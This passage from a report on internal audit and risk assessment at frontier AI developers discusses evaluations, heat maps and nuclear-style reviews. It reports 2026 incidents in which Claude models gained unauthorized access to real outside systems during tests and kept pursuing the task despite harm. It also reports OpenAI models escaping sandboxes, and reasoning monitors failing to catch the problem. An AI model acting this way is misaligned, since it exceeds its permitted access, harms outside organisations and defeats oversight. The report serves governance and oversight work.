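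A developer can therefore operate legally in the United States without an internal auditor ever having looked at its models. A developer that signs the Code must arrange some assurance about risk identification, but it has wide freedom in how to do so.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

On every board, Schuett writes, outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can report how large the risks are. The chief audit executive then reports how far the directors should trust that account, and might warn them, for example, that the method behind it is flawed.

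An AI developer's board gets much of its information about danger from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Schuett gives four reasons to doubt them and suggests what auditors could do about each.

A developer may never have tested its models for a particular ability. Auditors could examine how it decides which evaluations to run, and ask industry bodies what other developers test for. This is the closest Schuett comes to the search for missing risks. It resembles the comparison of two lists at the ice cream company and has the same flaw. Developers hire from the same small group of people and read the same research, so a danger that one overlooks may be missing from all their tests.

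Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. Schuett suggests that auditors use early results to predict later ones, and trust the evaluations less if the predictions fail. This test is attractive because it gives auditors a record of successes and failures when they have little other evidence, but it works only for abilities that somebody is already measuring.

Another reason for doubt is that the people who build a model often run its tests and want to release it, so they may play down a worrying result. Auditors could sit in on the discussion of results and challenge the interpretation. They would have to be careful, since an auditor who argues for one reading of the results can't easily give an independent opinion later on the decision to release the model.

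Finally, most evaluations record a model's behavior without explaining it, and would mislead everyone if a model behaved well only while being tested. Few auditors have the technical skill to test for deception themselves.

Schuett also proposes that auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Pausing development is expensive, so staff have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. Auditors can use interviews and documents to find out whether staff reached that conclusion honestly or just filled in the form. They could also commission an outside team to try to breach the company's security, because RAND researchers had found that developers could not keep out the most capable attackers.

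Schuett also suggests a less usual job for internal auditors, receiving reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power may be afraid to tell the manager who wants to release it. Internal auditors are independent of that manager but still inside the company, so the engineer can explain the problem to them without leaking secrets. This could be Schuett's most valuable suggestion for risk identification, because employees may know about a risk and have nobody to tell, as the mechanics at the ice cream company did.

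### The limits Schuett concedes

Schuett accepts that internal audit slows companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in its risk assessment. Fixing them might have taken weeks or months more. He argues that such a delay can be in a company's interest, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

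The Bard example is weak support for internal audit at AI developers. A wrong answer in a demonstration embarrasses the company, which therefore already has a strong reason to prevent another. The case for internal audit rests mainly on harm to other people, and a delay to prevent that harm may cost the company more than it saves.

Senior managers may also capture the auditors, since executives can use informal influence even when the auditors report to the board. Schuett describes staying independent as a constant struggle for every internal audit function, and he proposes adding outside auditors. He also thinks that governments will eventually have to regulate developers, perhaps by requiring internal audit, as regulators in some other industries do.

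The third limit is staffing, because internal audit has traditionally concentrated on finance and Schuett found few candidates who knew both auditing and AI. He recommends that developers both teach auditors about AI and teach AI governance experts to audit. OpenAI's recruitment also suggests a shortage. It offers its technology auditor $342,000 to $380,000 a year, about 29 percent more than the other two, although it also asks for more experience. OpenAI will accept "a demonstrated ability to develop these capabilities quickly" in place of experience with AI-assisted methods.

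Schuett mentions AI tools as another way to make up for missing skills, and OpenAI plans to have its internal auditors use AI to identify significant and emerging risks. A model can read far more documents than a person. But if auditors ask OpenAI's own model which risks OpenAI has missed, the answer is less independent than it looks, because the auditors are checking the work of the people who trained the model.

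He thinks these limits call for care but don't outweigh the benefits. That seems right for companies that will use internal audit properly. But in a footnote he raises the possibility, borrowed from research on external audit, that being seen to have auditors may matter more to a company than what the auditors do. If so, a developer could get most of the reputational benefit from a team that audits payroll and never examines the risks from its AI models.

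### Three layers of audit

Schuett left open what the auditors would do from day to day. Gomez and colleagues sort the possible work into three layers.

Audits of the model test whether evaluations reflect its real behavior and whether its safeguards block harmful requests. These audits examine the source of the danger directly, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and become outdated as people find new ways around the safeguards. They also do not show whether a thief could steal the model.

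Audits of the surrounding systems test access controls, monitoring and incident response. An auditor might check whether a suspicious pattern of use sets off an alert, and whether the people who receive it can cut off the user. Ordinary technology auditors can do much of this, and their findings stay valid for longer. But the auditors learn only whether the company would notice a successful attack on the safeguards, not how often such attacks succeed.

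Audits of governance examine who may approve a release, what they have to know first, and who can overrule them. These audits are the cheapest because they rely mostly on documents and interviews, but they can be badly misleading. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, yet it failed to patch weaknesses it knew about. An auditor who had read only the policies might have given it a good report.

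Gomez and colleagues favor combining the three layers of audit. Even together, the layers mostly contain controls over dangers that somebody has already named. Risk identification fits best under governance, as a decision about which dangers to test for, but auditors need to know a good deal about models to judge that decision. A developer that treated governance audits as the cheap layer, and staffed them with people who lack that knowledge, would probably get another audit that only counts signed forms.

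### Who should do the work

The ice cream company can safely show its cold store's log to the outside firm it hires. But an AI developer's logs might help someone steal a model or get around its safeguards, so choosing auditors is also a security decision.

Gomez and colleagues compare three arrangements for staffing internal audit. Employees can work within the company's own security and get to know its systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Those who come from the safety teams need a cooling-off period before they audit controls they helped design. An outside firm is quick to set up and looks more independent, but the company has to share more secrets with it, and the firm may hope to sell the company other services. In the mixed arrangement, a chief audit executive employed by the company plans the work and brings in specialists for particular audits.

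They prefer the mixed arrangement for AI developers because the most sensitive material can stay with employees, or even with the chief audit executive alone. A developer can also change its arrangement later. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit entirely in 2018, then moved to a mixture, and by 2024 did most of the work itself.

A mixture of employees and outsiders should also help with risk identification, because employees know whom to ask, while outsiders are more likely to think of something that nobody at the company has considered. The outsiders should come from more than one field, since a biologist and a bank's fraud investigator would probably miss different things.

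### How much auditors have to see

The IIA's standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to whatever they need. At an AI developer, that could include model weights, which are the numbers that training produces. A thief would need them to run the model. Gomez and colleagues divide the possible evidence into four kinds.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | Risk if it leaks | What auditors lose without it |
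|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, board minutes | Low | Any sound basis for planning |
| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Moderate | The ability to judge how a control should work |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Medium to high | Knowledge of what staff really do |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results | Highest | Direct evidence about the model and its security |

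Auditors can sometimes do useful work with little technical evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to find out whether people could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous. METR based its recommendations on the documentation, without testing the model. Where technical evidence is essential, a company can limit how much auditors see and for how long. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, temporary and rate-limited access to the internal reasoning of two models.

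Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to auditing risk identification than to auditing safeguards. To find out why a company never tested for some danger, auditors need the minutes of the meeting where the tests were chosen, the rejected proposals, and private conversations with researchers. Most of this evidence is structural, procedural or operational. Auditors would need technical evidence to establish that the danger is real, but they don't need to see the model's weights to report that nobody looked for it.

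Auditors most need operational evidence, which shows what staff do in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, where staff systematically failed to follow the written procedures. If a developer refuses interviews on security grounds, its auditors can give only limited assurance and should explain why.

### Guidance on auditing AI

Schuett also warned that no methodology existed for auditing frontier AI. COSO and the IIA have both published guidance on AI, but largely for companies other than frontier AI developers. COSO's February 2026 guidance on generative AI would help the ice cream company if its finance manager started using a chatbot to draft the accounts, because somebody would have to check the figures and control who could change the chatbot's instructions.

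The IIA published its framework for auditing AI in 2017 and 2018 and has since revised it. Schuett found the original's passages on the role of internal audit short and somewhat outdated. The framework is mainly for auditors whose organizations use AI. A developer could apply it to its own staff's use of AI, which matters at a company where models write much of the code. It would not help an auditor decide whether the company had tested a new model for the right dangers. The criteria for that have to come from the EU Code, the developer's own framework and the people who study these risks.

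### How outside auditors compare

Outsiders already check parts of a developer's work. Some, like METR and Apollo, test a model or review how the company tested it. Others certify its security or audit its accounts. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any of these checks covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

| Who checks | What they can see | Whom they answer to | Could they find a missing risk? |
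|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors on the staff | Potentially everything | The board | Yes, if the audit plan includes it |
| An outside firm doing internal audit | Whatever the company will share | The board | Yes, but they know the company less well |
| Evaluators such as METR | The model or documents covered by an agreement | Usually the company that invited them, though they may publish | Within the area they test |
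| Security certifiers | Security controls | The company that hires them | Rarely |
| The accounts' external auditors | Financial records | Shareholders, through the audit committee | Only if it affects the accounts |

External reviewers have no career to protect inside the company, but in most of these arrangements the company chooses them and decides what they see. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions, along with interviews. METR rated the strength of the evidence for each assumption. This approach kept the underlying information secret, but METR had to take some of the answers on trust.

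Since April 2026, Anthropic's Trust has been able to ask for an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. Before that, as GovAI explains, the policy committed the company to a third-party review only when a model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and the published report also had significant redactions. The change is an improvement because a reviewer who hopes to be hired again now has to satisfy the Trust as well as the managers under review, but it depends on the trustees using their new power.

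*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an outside audit deserves. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The scale would keep a company from presenting a two-week review of one model as proof that it is safe. But the scale measures how well auditors can verify what they examine, so a company could score highly even if it and its auditors examined the same incomplete list of dangers.

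Internal and outside auditors are more useful together than either is alone. Internal auditors are there when staff choose the tests, months before an outsider arrives, and can hear about concerns before they become problems. An outside auditor is better placed to object when the board itself accepts too much risk, particularly if the findings go to a regulator or the public. Internal auditors could make outside audits more productive by sharing the list of dangers that the company considered and decided not to test for.

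## Judging risks that have never caused a loss

After a developer lists a danger, somebody has to judge how serious it is, because a board can't give every listed danger the same attention. Under Principle 11 of COSO's 2017 framework, the organization "assesses the severity of risk", and under Principle 12 it ranks its risks as a basis for choosing responses. Neither principle prescribes a method. COSO and WBCSD observe that organizations commonly express severity as a combination of impact, which the framework defines as "the result or effect of a risk", and likelihood, "the possibility that a given event will occur".

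The ice cream company can use its record of breakdowns to estimate both for its cold store, but the usual methods work badly for a danger that has never caused a loss.

### Heat maps

A heat map is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Managers typically score each risk on both scales, multiply the scores, and color the grid from green for low products to red for high ones. The IIA, in its advice on Standard 13.2, describes auditors plotting risks on such a map to decide which to examine in an engagement.

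Suppose a developer uses these scales.

| Score | Chance in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 percent | Below $1 million |
| 2 | 1 to 5 percent | From $1 million |
| 3 | 5 to 20 percent | From $10 million |
| 4 | 20 to 50 percent | From $100 million |
| 5 | 50 percent or more | $1 billion or more |

A service outage that would cost $1 million and has a 50 percent chance of happening in a year scores 5 × 2 = 10. A catastrophe that would cost $100 billion and has a 1-in-10,000 chance scores 1 × 5 = 5. Managers who follow the map will deal with the outage first. But the expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 million a year, twenty times the $0.5 million expected from the outage.

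The scores go wrong because they are calculated by multiplying ranks instead of multiplying dollars by probabilities. The end categories are also far too wide. A safeguard that cut the chance of the catastrophe from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the expected loss from $500 million a year to $10 million, yet the score would stay at 5. A safety team asking for money to build the safeguard could not show any improvement on the map.

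Real scales have the same problem. In an example from COSO and WBCSD, the lowest likelihood rating is for events that occur once every five to ten years. Eskom, a South African power company, put all risks with a likelihood below 1 percent in a single column of its 2016 heat map. Scales like these work for frequent events such as late deliveries, but they give a 1-in-200 risk and a 1-in-a-million risk the same rating.

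Managers could avoid the scoring problem by multiplying the two estimates directly, but Luttenton and colleagues object that the result approximates an average loss, while many board decisions depend on the extremes. A company can budget for losing $10 million every year but not for a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of losing $100 billion, although the average loss is the same. Luttenton and colleagues recommend comparing risks by their range of outcomes, how fast conditions could change and how badly the risk could disrupt the company's objectives. They also want managers to specify triggers for reassessing severity, separate from limits on risk appetite. At an AI developer, an unexpectedly high test score could trigger a reassessment even if the model had not reached any capability threshold.

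Some organizations give likelihood less weight or leave it out. COSO and WBCSD describe a transport company that began to rate risks by impact and vulnerability after the 2008 financial crisis. It saw that a pandemic could cripple it, prepared alternative routes, and was ready when the H1N1 virus spread in 2009. In human rights work, companies assess severity only from the position of the people they might harm, and give it slightly more weight than likelihood. This approach would suit AI developers better than an ordinary heat map, because it keeps rare disasters near the top of the list and counts harm to outsiders directly. But people can imagine any number of terrible events, so a board still needs some idea of likelihood to decide how much to spend on each.

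### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a developer has operated for five years without a catastrophe, and that each year carried the same, independent chance of one. If that chance were 45 percent, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of five clean years (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Statisticians commonly use 5 percent as the cutoff for what they will attribute to luck. By that convention, the record rules out only yearly chances above about 45 percent.

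People have other reasons for believing the chance is far below 45 percent, and the five years without a loss add almost nothing to those reasons. A director who at first thought yearly chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 equally likely should now favor the lower one by only about 51 to 49. Five years without a loss would happen 95 percent of the time if the yearly chance were 1 in 100, and 99.95 percent of the time if it were 1 in 10,000.

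For long records without an event, the upper limit on the yearly chance of one is roughly 3 divided by the number of years. Showing by experience alone that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 a year would therefore take about 30,000 company-years without an event. Twelve developers pooling their records would need 2,500 years. The world's nuclear power plants have accumulated only about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, and those years included accidents.

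Even this calculation is generous to the developers, because it assumes that the chance stays the same while their models keep changing.

### What can replace a loss history

Standard 14.1 requires auditors to gather information that is relevant, reliable and sufficient. Information is relevant if it fits the engagement's objectives and scope, and reliable if it is factual and current. It is sufficient if it supports the analysis and would let another prudent, informed and competent person repeat the work and reach the same conclusions.

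Auditors can easily meet the last condition for the cold store, since anyone with the repair records would arrive at about $10,000 a year. But two auditors estimating the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic might differ by a factor of a thousand, and neither could prove the other wrong. COSO and WBCSD quote the reinsurer Swiss Re, which holds that predicting complex losses takes either a sound understanding of cause and effect or a detailed loss history, and that neither is available for the risks of the future. This view is a little too pessimistic for AI, because developers can test some of the causes. Four kinds of evidence can partly replace a loss history.

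| Evidence | What an auditor can check | What remains opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Which model the team tested, when, how often and with which safeguards, and whether someone else gets the same results | Whether the model will behave the same way outside the test |
| Near misses | Whether staff record them, and whether a search of the logs finds more | How close each one came to a catastrophe |
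| Structured expert judgment | Who took part, what interests they had, what the questions were and how far the answers differed | The answers themselves |
| Scenario analysis | Whether the safeguards in each scenario exist and work | Whether a scenario is missing, and how likely the untestable steps are |

Evaluations can give a team evidence in a week that nobody could get by waiting for a loss. If a model misbehaves in none of 30,000 independent test runs, the team can say with 95 percent confidence that it would misbehave in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs of the same kind. But if people then run the model a million times a year, it could still misbehave 100 times in that year. Real use also differs from the test, and nobody can calculate how much that changes the failure rate.

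Developers have often used evaluations to argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that this argument no longer holds once models cross higher capability thresholds. The developer then has to show that its safeguards work, even though they fail at measurable rates. An auditor should therefore find out which of the two arguments a test result supports. A report that a model refused every harmful request shows that the safeguards worked against those requests, but it shows little about what the model could do without them.

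Near misses, events that could have led to a disaster but didn't, are more common than disasters, so auditors can count them. Suppose a developer records 20 a year. If 1 in 1,000 such events leads to a disaster, the yearly chance of one is about 2 percent. If 1 in 100,000 does, the chance is about 0.02 percent. Auditors can verify the number of recorded events but not the fraction that lead to disaster. They also have to be careful with trends, because the count depends partly on how willing staff are to report near misses.

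Expert judgment is the quickest substitute for loss data. COSO and WBCSD recommend the Delphi method for risks with little data. In this method, a panel of experts answers several rounds of questionnaires about impact and likelihood. COSO and WBCSD warn that subjective probabilities are inevitably biased, because people start from whatever evidence is at hand and then favor information that supports the position they already hold.

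How a company combines the experts' answers can matter as much as which experts it chooses. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The middle answer is 1 in 10,000, but the average is about 1 in 450. A manager who wanted a low figure could choose the middle answer after seeing the results, and nothing in the report would look wrong. An auditor can check that the company chose its method beforehand and that the board saw all five answers. The auditor can also ask the experts to estimate quantities that have already been measured, although doing well on those doesn't guarantee good estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

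Scenario analysis gives auditors the most to test. The ice cream company has never made a customer ill, but its managers can describe how it might. Bacteria would have to survive pasteurization, the test on the batch would have to miss them, and the recall would have to come too late. If the chances are 1 in 100 a year, 1 in 20 and 1 in 5, the overall chance is 1 in 10,000 a year. An auditor can check the first two against production and laboratory records and test the third with a practice recall, so only part of the estimate is guesswork.

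Multiplying the chances is valid only if each one is the chance of a failure given that the earlier failures have happened. If the same tired employee runs the pasteurizer and the tests, the chance of the test failing after the pasteurizer has failed might be 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 20, which would make the overall chance 1 in 1,000.

### How the nuclear industry reviews its estimates

Nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of rare accidents in this way for half a century. They start with an event such as a broken pipe and work out what follows if each safety system works or fails. Reactor cores almost never melt, but pumps and valves fail often enough to have a loss history, which gives nuclear engineers an advantage over AI developers.

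The first large study of this kind, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, concluded that the risk to the public was very small. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures and that its summary poorly reflected its contents. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a stuck valve let coolant escape and operators misread what was happening. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important dangers, and these scenarios proved more useful than the estimate of a very small risk that people remembered.

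American plants that want to use such an analysis to justify a change now generally have engineers from outside the team review it against a published technical standard. The reviewers record each weakness, and the plant has to resolve it or explain why it doesn't affect the decision. The commission also studies near misses. Its staff calculate the chance that a notable event at a working plant would have gone on to damage the core, and they class the event as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million. They derive the chance from a detailed model of the plant, which is better than guessing a conversion rate.

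Even so, the estimates can be too low. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five reactor cores in about 20,000 reactor-years, or roughly one every 4,000 reactor-years. Analyses of individual plants have often estimated less than one in 10,000 reactor-years. Three of the five cores were at Fukushima, where an earthquake cut the outside power supply and the tsunami that followed disabled most of the backup generators. Multiplying the generators' failure rates as if they were independent would have made losing so many at once seem practically impossible.

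OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes something similar for AI. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

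AI developers replace their models within months, whereas a reactor's design stays much the same for decades, and no table of failure rates exists for the parts of a language model. Even without knowing the overall probability of a disaster, developers could still adopt outside review, with written objections and replies, and work out how close each near miss came to disaster.

### The 2026 incidents as a test of the audit

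The audit steps described for the ice cream company revealed a missing technician, but the example was made up for that purpose. Events at AI developers in 2026 allow a harder test of those steps.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. One outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard evidence that they had reached the real internet, and that they kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm. It saw no attempt to conceal anything and no goals beyond the assigned task.

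The first incident took place in January 2026. If internal auditors had examined the company's risk identification in December 2025, with "test dangerous abilities without harming anybody" as one of the objectives, they would have asked what has to go right. The test environment has to be cut off from the outside world, and the partner has to set it up correctly. The auditors could have worked this out quickly without special knowledge of AI. They would also have had a criterion, since according to the model's instructions there was no connection. A technician could have checked that from inside the environment in minutes.

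So the audit would probably have added isolation failure to the risk register. It might also have prevented the four incidents, since Anthropic believes none would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The auditors would have been much less likely to foresee how the models behaved. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. If the company's specialists had not thought of that combination, auditors who knew less about models would have been very unlikely to think of it.

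This omission matters because poor isolation is only part of the hazard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute's testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online. A register entry reading "test environment is misconfigured" would not have covered this case. A better entry would have described a model causing harm outside its assigned targets and listed both open connections and the model's own conduct as causes.

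Even a well-worded entry might have received a low rating because, as far as anybody knew, nothing of the kind had happened. The January incident went unnoticed until August, so for about seven months Anthropic's record showed no incident of this kind, although one had occurred. A clean record is even weaker evidence of low risk when nobody has searched for incidents.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows what auditors could contribute. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The review had missed a set of transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident in August while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other cases as severe. An auditor would have started by checking the list of runs searched against a full list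 from a separate source, such as billing records. The auditor would also have wanted people, or another company's model, to recheck a sample of the transcripts Claude had cleared.

Auditors could also have kept the company from closing the matter too soon. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures and thought the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims from what they wrote. Anyone who had marked the July finding as resolved once the connections were shut would have left the biased reasoning unaddressed.

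The follow-up tests show the limits of the substitute evidence. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. An auditor can have someone repeat the tests and confirm both figures. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30 percent means for the real world. Some of its safeguards are also less independent than they look, because a model and its monitor could fail from the same cause, as the generators at Fukushima did. New monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that nothing was real.

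Hindsight makes all of this look easier than it was. Auditors in December 2025 might have listed forty hazards that seemed equally plausible and had time to test five. If they had chosen at random, this one would have had a 1-in-8 chance of being tested. It was easy to check, which improves those odds, but nobody can say by how much. Anthropic points to two earlier, milder examples of similar behavior in its published reports, but they come from Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, which it announced in April and June 2026, so neither example could have served as a warning before January. A competent audit would probably have identified the open connection as a risk, but probably not the conduct that made it dangerous.

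OpenAI's case deserves less leniency. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. By then the hazard was common knowledge, so a missing entry in a risk register can't explain the second event. The useful audit would have been a follow-up on whether the August fixes worked, which is the subject of the IIA's Standard 15.2.

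OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out controls for research, internal use and release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the strongest models keep testing the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. An auditor can test much of this by trying to reach the internet from a training job and timing a halt, but these tests cannot show whether the controls would hold against a much more capable model.

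### Whether such audits lend unearned confidence

The case for auditing the process is that many of the failures that make a catastrophe more likely are ordinary, and an auditor can find them without knowing how likely the catastrophe is. For example, an auditor can see that an open connection raises the probability of an AI-assisted attack, or that a search for incidents skipped some records. Gomez and colleagues note that organizational weaknesses largely fall outside tests of the models themselves, so they may go unexamined without something like internal audit.

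Directors may take more assurance from an audit than the auditors can support. An auditor checks that managers held the workshop, consulted experts and documented the rating, and then reports that the process is effective. The rating of "rare" is still a guess. Luttenton and colleagues warn against false precision and advise managers not to pretend to quantify a risk when the data are too weak, but an audit can make that pretense more convincing.

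The IIA's standards increase the danger, because Standard 14.2 requires auditors to give assurance whenever they find no gap. This does little harm in payroll, because employees who are paid the wrong amount will complain. But a process for assessing catastrophic risk can meet every criterion for years while its estimates are wrong by a factor of a hundred, and nothing will happen to reveal the error.

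An audit could also give directors unearned confidence that cancels its benefit. Suppose an audit leads a developer to fix some weaknesses, which reduces the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 10 in 10,000 to 8. If the reassured directors then allow less testing before the next release, and this raises the chance by half, to 12 in 10,000, the company would have been safer without the audit. Research on internal audit has not measured whether boards respond this way for risks of this kind.

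The objection is strongest against audits that test only whether people followed the procedure. It is weaker against an audit that checks the connection, reruns a sample of the evaluations and compares the incident search with an independent list, because such an audit can fail the company for getting facts wrong. Giving up these checks because some directors might misread the result would be a mistake.

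Auditors can reduce the misreading by refusing to let an opinion on the process cover the estimate. They can also report the lack of evidence as a finding, which they usually should for a risk without a loss history. With the five experts' answers, the report to the board might read:

> The safety team ran its planned tests on the model it intends to release, and outside reviewers obtained the same results on a sample. The estimated 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a catastrophe is the median of five experts' estimates, which ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. We found no evidence that would confirm or refute that figure, so we give no assurance on it.

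Directors who read this can still approve the release, but they can't later claim that the auditors had vouched for the number.
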